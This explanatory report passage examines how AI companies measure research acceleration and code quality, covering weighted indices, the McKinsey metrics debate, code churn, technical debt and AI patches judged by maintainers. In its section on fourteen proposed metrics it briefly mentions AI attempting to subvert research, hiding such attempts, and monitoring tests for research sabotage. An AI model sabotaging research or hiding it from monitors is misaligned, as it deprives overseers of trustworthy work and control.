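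However, reporting several measures helps only if they can move in different directions. Lines, commits, files and pull requests all rise when agents write more code, so reporting all four adds little to reporting one. A measure of quality can have the same flaw. Microsoft divides the number of pull requests by the number of incidents to see whether teams are building faster without breaking more. Suppose a team used to complete 800 pull requests a year and have 40 incidents, or 20 pull requests per incident. If agents raise these numbers to 6,400 and 160, the ratio doubles to 40, even though the team now has to deal with four times as many incidents.

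Houck and colleagues suggest a way to judge several measures without weighing them against each other. Microsoft groups its measures into speed, ease and quality. Under a rule called Do No Harm, a gain in one counts only if the other two hold steady or improve. The team that runs the checkout page would fail this test in July because its failure rate doubled.

The rule helps identify a bad trade, but it doesn't measure how good a good one is. It also lets a tiny loss cancel a huge gain, and its result can depend on when the company measures. During the burnout of 2020, one organisation at Microsoft gave its developers two unplanned days off. Pull requests fell on those days, but developers caught up within 14 days, and the relief from burnout lasted 14 weeks. An assessment after three days would have found harm that no longer showed after a month.

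### Why people still want one number

Some decisions need a yes or no answer. OpenAI's safety framework, as Chan and colleagues quote it, sets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model that has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress. A company can't tell from a table of indicators whether it has crossed either threshold unless someone has decided how to combine them.

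Forecasters have the same need, since a model of future AI progress requires a value for the speed of research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that metrics of AI's contribution to AI research would be the most direct evidence on whether progress is about to accelerate. It also warns that companies may need growing automation just to maintain their current pace. Separate figures for code, agent hours and survey answers don't show which of these is happening, but METR's October assessment of Anthropic's overall rate of progress comes closer to doing so.

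A single number can also make it harder to mislead people. A company with a dashboard can stress merged code one year and agent hours the next, depending on which looks better. Even if nothing has improved, a company that tracks 14 independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a convincing gain by luck, has a 51 per cent chance of seeing at least one such gain. If it has to choose its headline measure in advance and keep to it, it can't switch to whichever indicator looks best.

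People who argue for several measures often also build single numbers. Microsoft calculates the share of "bad developer days", which are days with too much friction from any combination of sources, such as failed builds, incidents and constant switching between tasks. By this measure, 52 per cent of its developers' days were bad. One large organisation at the company set out to reduce meetings, and within eight weeks its bad days fell by a quarter. Time to concentrate, one component of the measure, explained just half of the fall, which Microsoft could work out only because it had kept the components.

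### The same data, 1.4 or 2.5

Suppose an AI company has the same staff and the same amount of compute for experiments as last year, and tracks three indicators.

| Indicator | Last year | This year | Ratio | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines per researcher per month | 3,000 | 12,000 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Experiments per researcher per month | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ideas adopted into the next model | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

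Under weights A, the summary is (0.4 × 4) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.3 × 1) = 2.5. Under weights B, it is (0.1 × 4) + (0.1 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.4. Both sets are defensible, since A weights the indicators almost equally and B favours the one most closely tied to producing a better model. The company can therefore report that research is 2.5 times as productive while a critic puts the figure at 1.4, even though they agree on the data.

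Keeping the weights fixed doesn't fully solve this. If next year's ratios, still compared with the original year, are 5, 2 and 0.75, the summary rises from 2.5 to about 2.8 under weights A but falls from 1.4 to 1.3 under weights B, so the two sides would disagree even about whether the company was speeding up.

The kind of average matters too. If one indicator doubles and another halves, their ratios average 1.25, an apparent gain of 25 per cent. But if we swap the two periods, the average is still 1.25, so each period looks better than the other. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios together, avoids this contradiction. For the company in the table, it is about 2.1 under weights A (4^0.4 × 2^0.3 × 1^0.3) and about 1.2 under weights B.

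Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift is a geometric mean of this kind, weighted by the share of time researchers spent on each type of work. Those weights have a justification, because code and other work are separate inputs and people presumably divide their time between them for a reason. The three indicators in the table are not separate inputs, because the code goes into the experiments and the experiments test the ideas. Averaging them therefore counts much of the same work two or three times.

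An AI company would struggle to set the weights by checking which combination of indicators best predicted past progress. It has perhaps a handful of comparable model generations, and its indicators change meaning whenever its agents improve. This method works for something like heart disease, where doctors have records of many thousands of patients.

A count of 12 adopted ideas is too unreliable to report on its own, although that would be the simplest solution. If adoptions happen independently and at a steady rate, a 95 per cent interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.45 to 2.2. This uncertainty alone gives the summary of 1.4 a range of 1.0 to 2.4 and the summary of 2.5 a range of 2.3 to 2.9. The second looks more precise because it relies more on merged lines, which are easier to count but matter less.

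### Fourteen metrics for AI research

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for companies to track as AI takes over more of their research. The metrics are meant to show how much of the work AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee it. The table covers nine of them.

| Metric | What it adds | Why it isn't enough | Nearest SPACE dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
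| AI scores on research tasks | Early sign of what AI could automate | Real research has vaguer goals and longer projects | None |
| Compute needed to reach a given score | Direct evidence of progress | Doesn't show whether AI caused it | Performance |
| Staff views on AI's help | Comparison between tasks and teams | People can misjudge their own gains | Efficiency |
| How researchers spend their time | Shift from doing work to directing and checking AI | Time spent is not output | Efficiency |
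| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Errors that people missed | Later checks may miss them too | Performance |
| AI's role in major decisions | Influence on, for example, which models to train | Relies on subjective answers | None |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Misbehaviour in real work | AI may hide it | None |
| How the company uses its compute | Shift towards running AI for its own staff | Customer demand also affects it | None |
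| Compute's share of research spending | Signs that machines are replacing labour | Depends on chip prices and training budgets | None |

The other five are trials comparing people, AI, and the two together; tests of whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI instructed to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the number and performance of researchers; and lists of what AI may do without human approval.

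Most of these have no real counterpart in SPACE, which concerns human developers and the conditions they work in. It has no dimension for compute. If Ana's group received twice as many chips, its researchers would wait less and finish more experiments, so both activity and efficiency would improve. Someone who tracked only the SPACE dimensions could easily attribute the improvement to AI.

SPACE also has no dimension for oversight. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company produces 1,000 code changes a week, all of which need careful review, and people review 800 of them. With AI the company produces 5,000 changes and, with better tools, people review 1,500. Oversight has almost doubled, but the gap has grown from 200 changes to 3,500. If the company averaged the gap with its speed measures,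 a large enough gain in speed would hide that growth.

Apart from time spent in meetings, the 14 metrics include almost nothing about whether researchers are exhausted or still learn from each other. This matters for oversight as well as morale, since a tired reviewer probably misses more problems.

Chan and colleagues say that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and compute's share of spending is an example. Suppose a company spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on everything else, so compute's share is 80 per cent. If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86 per cent without any automation. Data on how the company uses its compute would help show whether more of it was going to AI agents that work for the staff.

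The pace of progress can also change suddenly while the metrics barely move. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes 10 times as fast under Amdahl's law, as long as compute isn't a limit. If AI's share rises to 95 per cent, research becomes 20 times as fast. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For instance, a rise in both AI's role in major decisions and the number of defects in its work is more worrying than a rise in only one of them.

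The public is unlikely to see all the metrics. Chan and colleagues rate those on AI's role in major decisions and the use of compute as highly commercially sensitive, but not test scores or staff surveys. Companies will probably publish strong test scores without being required to, and they can leave out weak ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that current evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that Congress legislate for transparency. For the most sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

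### What a headline number needs

A company can publish one number for speed without averaging measures of different things if it chooses one quantity to estimate and uses its measures as evidence about it. Overall research acceleration would suit Anthropic's threshold, and researcher uplift would suit a study of how jobs are changing. Oversight needs separate figures, because faster research doesn't make up for worse oversight.

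The number should come with a definition detailed enough for another company to apply. Epoch AI has proposed a shared list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. Companies could then use the same terms to report where AI helps. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and hopes publishing them will help the field agree on standards.

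A reported number also needs a baseline. Anthropic's figure for merged code compares two periods, while its staff's estimate compares work with and without AI. The same quantity can have two correct values, depending on the baseline. If AI made a company's research twice as fast in its first year of use and doubled the speed again in its second, the company is now twice as fast as a year ago and four times as fast as it would be without AI.

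An interval should cover uncertainty about the method as well as chance. If reasonable people would choose different weights, as in the constructed example, the company should show how much the result depends on the weights. It should also publish the component measures, so that others can try their own weights and see which component caused a change in the result.

The company in that example could report that, with the same staff and the same compute for experiments, it adopted as many ideas as last year (a ratio of 1.0, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.2). It would also report that merged lines rose fourfold and experiments twofold. This is less impressive than a headline of 2.5, and the interval is wide enough that the rate at which the company finds useful ideas could have halved or doubled.

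## What did the dispute over McKinsey's developer metrics show?

Executives have asked for headline numbers about ordinary software teams too, and in 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey offered them some. McKinsey's *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, which Commoncog's *Beck's Measurement Model* dates to August 17, combines DORA and SPACE measures with four of the firm's own:

- Inner and outer loop time. The inner loop is coding, building and unit testing, which checks small pieces of a program. The outer loop is the other work needed to get code to users, such as integration and deployment.
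- A Developer Velocity Index benchmark, which scores a company's technology, working practices and organisation by survey and compares it with its peers.
- Contribution analysis, which assesses what each person contributes to a team's backlog (its list of work to do). McKinsey starts from task-tracking software such as Jira and adjusts the data with a proprietary algorithm.
- A talent capability score, which summarises the skills of a company's developers. Ideally most of them fall in the middle range.

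Beck at first thought the article was too absurd and naive to be worth criticising in detail, but two weeks later he and Orosz published a two-part reply.

### Why executives want a number

In *Bad news*, Beck describes the kind of board meeting that creates demand for such measures. The head of sales says that each salesperson costs $500,000 and brings in $1 million, so another $20 million of budget will bring in $40 million. The head of engineering talks vaguely about scaling and needing more staff. Beck accepts that a chief financial officer needs to know whether engineering is worth the money.

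If engineers refuse to answer, executives still have to decide. Beck and Orosz list some of the ways companies choose whom to lay off, including consulting old performance reviews, dismissing the newest staff first, and counting pull requests. In its article, McKinsey warns against simple counts of lines or commits and says deployment frequency is not a useful way to track individuals. A company that followed this advice would probably do better than one that counted pull requests in a hurry.

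But the sales figures are weaker than they look. The pitch relies on 40 new salespeople selling as much as the existing ones, and on giving them all the credit for sales of products that engineers built. Bimson (2024) adds in *McProductivity* that salespeople can delay a deal until the next reporting period or offer large discounts to close one early.

Some engineering leaders welcomed the debate even though they disliked parts of McKinsey's framework. Keren and Vaughn (2023), in *The McKinsey Developer Productivity Debate*, both liked the article until it reached individual metrics. Ori Keren, who runs the metrics company LinearB, thought it expressed a real frustration among executives, who see engineering as an expensive black box. Kelly Vaughn, an engineering director at the video company Spot AI, called the debate "exactly what we needed".

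### Results that outsiders can't check

McKinsey reported that nearly 20 companies had used its approach. Customers reported 20 to 30 per cent fewer defects, employee experience scores improved by 20 per cent, and customer satisfaction ratings rose by 60 percentage points. These improvements may be valuable, but none measures productivity, because none compares output with input. McKinsey also didn't say how it had selected the results, how long they took, or how similar companies had done without its help.

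North objects in *McKinsey Developer Productivity Review* that 20 companies are too few to generalise from. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, and a larger sample would not solve it. Companies that hire consultants to fix their software development often change several things at once, and those that were doing unusually badly would tend to improve anyway.

The following May, McKinsey's *Can software developer productivity really be measured?* (2024) put the number of companies at more than 50 and changed some of the results. It reported that products launched in 30 to 40 per cent less time and that customer satisfaction had improved by 60 per cent. The earlier article had said 60 percentage points, and McKinsey didn't explain the difference. If half of a company's customers were satisfied to begin with, a 60 per cent improvement would bring the share to 80 per cent, but a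 60-point rise would be impossible.

An earlier McKinsey paper, *Developer Velocity* (Srivastava, Trehan and colleagues, 2020), partly explains how the company calculates its Developer Velocity Index, although Bimson complains that McKinsey gave no explanation. The paper lists 46 drivers of performance, such as test automation and psychological safety. Technology executives at 440 large companies rated their own company on these drivers, and the index gives equal weight to three broad categories. Its description of the method leaves out the survey questions and the weights within each category, so another researcher couldn't reproduce a company's score.

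Srivastava and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between the index and innovation. But executives also scored their own company's innovation, so an optimistic executive would raise both scores. Revenue growth is a better test because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Among 239 companies, the top quarter on the index had grown four to five times as fast as the bottom quarter. But the growth figures cover 2014 to 2018 and the paper appeared in April 2020, so much of the growth may have come before the ratings. Fast-growing companies can also afford better tools, which Srivastava and colleagues call the top contributor to business success. Microsoft, which sells such tools, has promoted the index as "a single holistic metric".

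An AI company could easily build a similar index of research acceleration from private benchmarks, staff ratings and weights it chose itself. If the index rose, outsiders couldn't tell whether research had become faster or the company had changed the weights. LinkedIn reserves the right to change the weights in its own developer experience index at any time, according to Orosz and Noda's *Measuring Developer Productivity*. It therefore sensibly doesn't track the index over time and tells teams never to set goals for it.

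### How a survey at Facebook lost its value

Beck and Orosz mainly object that nearly all the metrics McKinsey added measure effort or output, the two stages furthest from value for the company. They argue that customers and investors don't care about these measures, and that collecting them gets in the way of results that people do care about.

Beck's best evidence comes from seven years at Facebook, where Beck helped introduce surveys like those McKinsey recommends. For about a year the surveys gave useful information about how developers felt. Then people combined the answers into an overall score to follow trends. A year later the scores began to appear in performance reviews, and after another year they became goals, such as moving from 4.2 to 4.5 in one review period. A manager's score was the average of their reports' scores, and a director's was the average of their managers' scores.

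Directors then pressed managers for better numbers, and managers offered their staff good reviews in return for a 5. Directors also cut teams with poor scores, whether or not that made sense for the organisation. By the end, Beck says, the company knew less about how things were going than when it started.

This is one person's recollection, but it describes the mechanism clearly. The objection about effort and output doesn't fit this case very well, because Facebook was asking developers how they felt, not counting their code. The survey failed because managers attached rewards to it. Outcome measures can fail in the same way, as Beck and Orosz show in the second part of their reply. A star salesperson kept several customers waiting until the end of each quarter and closed those deals only if the quota required it. A recruiter persuaded every candidate to accept an offer, apparently by promising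 some of them ten times the bonus they later received.

Uber's dashboard of engineering statistics did less harm than Facebook's measure. Orosz and Beck report in *Measuring developer productivity?* that after Uber introduced it, engineers submitted smaller code changes and far more of them, which raised the cost of automated testing. Some managers set targets for the number of changes, which engineers easily met by splitting their work. But most teams used the dashboard to find problems, and after a year it was just one metric among many.

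The critics' classification is also doubtful. Beck and Orosz place all four of the older DORA measures under outcome or impact. Keren thinks they belong one stage earlier, and Vaughn agrees that change failure rate isn't an impact, because you still have to ask why it matters. Deployments are things a team produces, so deployment frequency is an output by Beck and Orosz's own definitions. Their proposal has a similar problem. Beck wants each team to please a customer at least once a week, while Orosz wants each team to release one customer-facing thing a week. Both call their target an output, and a team could meet Orosz's by releasing something that nobody wants.

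Keren also defends measuring effort, as long as companies look at processes and teams rather than individuals. If developers wait an hour for each build, customers may never notice, but the company should know. Some critics also overlooked parts of the framework. LeadDev's *What McKinsey got wrong about developer productivity* (2023) says that the framework measures only effort or output and that trust is clearly absent. Yet LeadDev also describes McKinsey's table of measures, which includes customer satisfaction and reliability, and psychological safety is one of the index's 46 drivers.

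### Is design work lost coding time?

McKinsey said that top technology companies aim for developers to spend up to 70 per cent of their time in the inner loop. In one example it gave, a company's most talented developers were spending too much time on design sessions and on coordinating with other teams, so the company changed their roles to let them "do what they do best: code".

Vaughn laughed out loud at this example and said that developers who skip those conversations build features that customers don't want or that somebody else is already building. Keren added that the best engineers are often the best readers of code, so a company that keeps them writing code loses its best reviewers.

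McKinsey had said that generative AI could let developers finish tasks up to twice as fast. North, who goes through McKinsey's article claim by claim, replies that typing code is only a modest part of programming. A later McKinsey article says that pilots show AI raising developer productivity by as much as 15 to 25 per cent. Under Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of 26 to 40 per cent of the work would produce those gains.

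North also defends two tasks that McKinsey called low-value. Managing test data matters because mistakes can cause harm, as when an internet provider used real addresses in a test and told 16,000 customers that it was cutting off their broadband. Setting up infrastructure well can cut the cost of cloud computing by a factor of 10 or even 100. These are good reasons to do the work carefully, but McKinsey's example company built tools to automate the work rather than dropping it, and North also recommends an automated release process. North's argument about design is stronger, and McKinsey's 2024 article says that early design work in the outer loop "has real value".

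Inner-loop time would be an especially bad measure of AI research. With AI, Ana spends 10 per cent of her time writing code, down from 40 per cent, but finishes 50 per cent more experiments. A manager could raise that share again only by stopping her from using AI to write code or by cutting the time she spends thinking about her results.

The measure would also count time spent choosing experiments as a distraction. Ana's company tests ten ideas each month and adopts two on average. If its best researchers spent more time arguing about which ideas to test, and this raised the average to three in ten, the company would adopt 50 per cent more ideas with no extra code or compute.

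Some software companies measure parts of this work. Orosz and Noda report that Uber tracks how many design documents its engineers write, and that Etsy tracks how many experiments its teams start, how many they stop and how many have a positive result. Etsy's measures would suit a research group better, because an agent can produce design documents in bulk. But a group can raise its success rate by testing only safe ideas. Beck and Orosz compare innovative engineering to oil exploration, where a company drills several wells because it can't know which will produce oil. A company that avoided dry wells altogether would probably miss some of the best fields.

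### Crediting individuals with a team's results

McKinsey's article calls software development collaborative but still proposes analysing individual contributions, partly so that team leaders can "manage clear expectations for output". Bimson points out that the SPACE paper, which McKinsey drew on, advises companies to report only anonymised results for teams or larger groups. McKinsey's 2024 article says that all its data is anonymous, and that companies shouldn't use it to manage performance, set targets or compare teams. This answers much of the criticism but is hard to reconcile with the original proposal, because a manager can't set expectations for someone whose data is anonymous.

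North says that measuring one person's contribution makes as little sense as measuring one piston's contribution to an engine. Beck and Orosz consider a more hopeful comparison with ice hockey, where a statistic called plus-minus compares the goals a team scores and concedes while a given player is on the ice. Plus-minus works because teams play often and everyone agrees on what counts as a goal. Software projects last much longer than games and have no simple score.

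Companies still have to decide whom to promote. North suggests finding out "who the real contributors are" by asking colleagues whom they most want on the team and why. In Runtime's *Some businesses want to rank developers like salespeople*, Camille Fournier of J.P. Morgan says that a manager who works directly with engineers shouldn't need many metrics to tell who is productive. Such judgements can favour popular people, but they can also include help that no task tracker records.

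Individual figures can also be useful to the person they describe. Arvind Jain, who runs the software company Glean, tells Runtime that its engineers can see their own line counts and trends, but that the company doesn't judge anyone by them. Harvey warns that such figures eventually reach an executive, who draws a line through the list without knowing the context. Managers seem less worried about this than developers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Has Outpaced How Companies Measure Developer Productivity, Report Finds* describes a survey in which managers were nearly four times as likely to have no concerns about how companies would use AI productivity data.

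Luck makes individual results even less informative in research. Suppose ten equally good researchers each test five ideas a year, and each idea has a one-in-five chance of success. In any year, about a third of the researchers will have no successes (0.8^5 is 0.33), and about a quarter will have two or more. A manager who ranked them by their results would mistake luck for ability. The group's total is steadier, averaging ten successes a year and falling between seven and thirteen in about four years out of five.

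Even with many years of data, a manager would have to decide who gets credit for each success. One researcher may have proposed the idea, another designed the test, and a third directed the agents that wrote the code. A colleague who spends a month finding a bug that invalidates three apparent successes would add nothing to their own count and would lower other researchers' counts.

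## How much AI-written code has to be redone?

Some of the code engineers merge only replaces or repairs earlier code, so when a company's output rises severalfold, we need to know how much of the increase is rework.

### Churn, rework and debt

Code churn is the share of new code that someone changes or deletes soon afterwards. GitClear, a company that sells code analysis, counts changes and deletions made within two weeks. Its chief executive, Harding (2024), studied 153 million changed lines and projected that churn would be twice as high in 2024 as in 2021, before AI assistants became common.

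Git records which lines each commit adds and removes. To compute churn, a script takes every line added on a given day and looks for the first later commit that changes or deletes it. If programmers add 1,000 lines on March 1, then change 60 of them and delete another 30 by March 14, churn is 9 per cent.

The script can count a function moved to another file as deleted, or a reformatted file as rewritten. A few huge changes can also outweigh all the others. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, imagine a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The share of code modified is 91 per cent if every line counts equally, but 1 per cent if every pull request does.

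Rework is effort spent correcting or replacing earlier work, and churn measures it poorly. An engineer who merges a plain version of a web page on Monday and improves it on Wednesday creates churn without having made a mistake. Bill Atkinson's habit of rewriting software five times would have produced a lot of churn too. Churn measured over two weeks also misses a bug that surfaces after six months, which may take two days to find and one line to fix. DORA's rework rate comes closer to measuring rework because it counts unplanned fixes, but it includes only those that reach production.

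Technical debt is harder to measure because most of the extra work it causes comes later. Researchers estimate it with static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. A common tool, SonarQube, counts warnings about possible bugs, security problems and code that is hard to maintain. It also measures duplication, which matters because a bug in copied code needs fixing in every copy, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow. None of these measures estimates how many hours of work the debt will add. Some warnings are false alarms, and bad code that nobody needs to change may not add any work.

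### How a threefold gain becomes twofold

A simple way to adjust output for quality is to subtract both kinds of loss:

net output = gross output − output lost to repairs − discarded output.

Suppose a team works 840 hours a month. Before it had AI, each feature took 24 hours to build and 6 hours to repair over the following months. AI cuts the building time to 8 hours but doesn't speed up repairs, and the team now discards one feature in five instead of one in seven.

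| Features per month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gross output, if the team only built | 35 | 105 |
| Lost to repairs | 7 | 45 |
| Discarded after building | 4 | 12 |
| Net output | 24 | 48 |

Gross output triples but net output only doubles. Most of the loss comes from repairs. Each feature needs as much repair as it used to, but each hour of repair now takes the place of three times as many new features. The higher discard rate matters less, since the team would keep only about 2.1 times as many features as before even if the rate hadn't risen.

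The loss also takes time to appear, so a company that measured only the first month with AI would report a threefold gain. In that month, the team spends 168 hours repairing features it built before adopting AI, which leaves enough time to build 84 new ones, up from 28. As the new features start to need repairs, the number falls to 60.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, also sped up at first and then slowed down. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified 806 such projects by their Cursor configuration files and matched them with 1,380 similar projects without those files. It compared how the two groups changed over the same months, to cancel out trends that affected both.

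In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 29 per cent, static-analysis warnings by 30 per cent and complexity by 42 per cent, while duplication didn't change significantly. Warnings and complexity stayed high after the gain in output had disappeared.

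This looks like the invented team's experience, but debt probably explains only part of it. In the model that He and colleagues fitted, cancelling Cursor's effect on speed would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. They suspect many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The projects kept some of their extra speed in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files.

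Warnings and complexity are also totals for a whole codebase, so they rise in any project that grows. After adjusting for growth, the study finds no effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9 per cent increase in complexity. That suggests code written with Cursor was somewhat more complicated than human code but no more prone to warnings. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and they adopted Cursor by March 2025, when agents were much weaker.

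### Patches that pass the tests

Another way to judge AI code is to check by hand whether it is ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests on 38 per cent of its tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model real bug reports and tests whether its patches fix them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score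 50. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, and the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

A rejected patch may still have had some value. Some patches had real bugs, but maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and most of its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality.

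These failures would not appear as churn, because they happen before merging. The same is true of code that developers generate and never use. In DX's *AI in engineering*, the researcher Brian Houck cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found very little AI-written code reaches deployment.

### Following merged code

The best evidence on merged code comes from studies that follow individual lines for months. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within the same project, programmers and agents changed or deleted agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones. The estimated rate was 11 per cent higher for agent-written lines, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 15 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher.

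Within 180 days, however, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0 per cent of agent-written lines, compared with 2.7 per cent of human-written lines. The difference per line is small, but the number of lines to fix also depends on how much code a team merges. At those rates, a team that merges 10,000 human-written lines can expect to fix 270 of them, and one that merges 30,000 agent-written lines can expect to fix 1,200, more than four times as many.

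Xia and Miller identified bug fixes by the files each commit changed and the words in its message, and used a language model to decide unclear cases. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-ran five published methods on their own data, from 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects. They also found no significant difference in how long agent and human code lasted within a project, but whether agent code needed more bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits. Such classifiers can be badly wrong, as one version of the keyword rules in Rahman and colleagues' earlier study was. It searched for "auth", as in authentication, and also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to commit messages. As a result, 30 per cent of the commits that modified agent code appeared to be testing and security work, against 19 per cent for human code.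 With whole-word matching, the shares were 3.9 and 3.5 per cent.

Their newer study tries 88 combinations of methods. Code from agents that people supervise closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last at least as long as human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed people modifying Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, so a commit that deletes 5,000 lines is closer to one event than to 5,000. After they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 comparisons showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

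Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran static analysis before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits. The commits introduced slightly fewer minor maintainability problems than they fixed, but about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Of all the problems they introduced, 22.7 per cent were still there in the latest version of the code. Without the same analysis of human commits, we can't tell whether people would have left fewer problems.

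### What GitClear's data can't show

GitClear reports worse figures in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), which compared developers in commercial teams over 2,172 developer-weeks. Regular AI users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users but had 9.4 times as much churn, which is more than twice as much churn per unit of output.

This doesn't show that AI caused the churn. Harding attributes most of the gap in output to the kind of people who use AI, such as senior engineers and people at startups. He found that regular users produced only 25 per cent more than they had a year earlier. The gap in churn could have the same explanation, since people at startups build prototypes and often rewrite them. He also acknowledges that churn has many causes, including indecision about what the product should do.

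AI-written code does not seem to be generally disposable. In the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues followed, programmers had modified 8.3 per cent of lines from supervised agents within 14 days of merging, compared with 12.0 per cent of Devin's lines and 9.6 per cent of human lines. GitClear's concern has also shifted away from churn. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that in GitClear's newest study, of 623 million changes, churn rose "only somewhat", but duplication was 81 per cent above its level before AI, and code that hides errors instead of dealing with them was up 47 per cent.

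GitClear and the Cursor study define duplication differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. GitClear counts any five consecutive repeated lines, while SonarQube, the tool used in the Cursor study, usually requires about ten statements. GitClear's data covers all commits, of which only a quarter were AI-assisted, and compares different years rather than similar projects with and without AI, so it can show that code is changing but not how much of the change is due to AI. GitClear also sells tools for detecting these problems.

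### Is debt cheaper when agents can repay it?

Most of these studies cover code from 2025, and models have improved since. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 but roughly as good by June 2026, though not everyone agreed. These are the opinions of people whose employer sells the model, but they fit the improvement METR's maintainers saw. Even if AI code is as good as human code, there would be more to repair in total, because engineers merge so much more code.

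Agents can also do some of the repairing. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

The invented team's gain depends heavily on repair time. If AI cuts repairs from 6 hours per feature to 2, net output rises to 2.8 times its old level, close to the full threefold gain. If agents write code that takes 12 hours per feature to repair, net output rises to only 1.4 times its old level. Measures like duplication can't distinguish these cases. Updating five copies of a function is tedious for a person, but an agent that finds all five may update them in a minute.

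DX finds that developers feel increasingly comfortable changing their code but less confident that their changes won't break something. Their answers to these two questions used to rise and fall together. Technical debt may therefore be adding less time to making changes and more time to checking them.

### When the output is a finding

Researchers write a lot of code they never intend to keep. Someone testing a filter for near-duplicate web pages might write 600 lines to compare models trained with and without it, then delete them a week later when the answer is clear. If those lines were in the shared codebase, their churn would be 100 per cent, although nothing went wrong. Churn is more informative for code that many researchers rely on, such as training libraries.

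The opposite error is more serious. Suppose a bug makes the filter delete every page containing a table. The filter then seems to make the model worse, so the group abandons it. Nobody edits the code again, so churn is zero, but the group has lost a good idea.

A mistake in a shared test can also affect results elsewhere. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes coding benchmarks with tests so strict that they can reject correct solutions, because they check for one particular fix. Correcting such a test may take only a few lines of code, but every comparison that relied on it needs to be rechecked.

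For research, quality-adjusted output could be the number of findings, including disappointing ones, minus those that turn out to be wrong, minus the findings the group could have produced with the time and compute it spent on correcting them. Three measures would help to estimate the losses:

- **Reruns:** the share of experimental compute that goes on redoing faulty experiments. Compute is a better unit than hours here because, as Anthropic points out, running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses chips.
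- **Failed replications:** the share of findings that don't hold up when the group repeats a random sample of them with new code.
- **Withdrawn results:** the number of findings that the group retracts or corrects, with how long each one stood and how many experiments relied on it.

The delay before a withdrawal matters more as research gets faster. Suppose colleagues run 12 follow-up experiments on each finding, spread evenly over six months, and an error takes three months to discover. Six of the experiments are wasted. If AI lets them finish all 12 in two months but errors still take three months to discover, each error wastes twice as many experiments, even though the group is no more careless than before.

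Some findings are correct but apply less widely than people hoped. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers working for about a week. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It still holds under the conditions tested, so it shouldn't be withdrawn. A group could record that it had narrowed the claim, and give the result less weight than one that works at full scale.

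A group may withdraw more findings because it is making more mistakes or because it is catching more of them. Replicating a random sample of its findings helps to show which. If withdrawals double while the number of findings stays the same and the share of failed replications remains at 10 per cent, the group is probably getting better at finding its errors.

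## Can people tell how much faster AI makes them?

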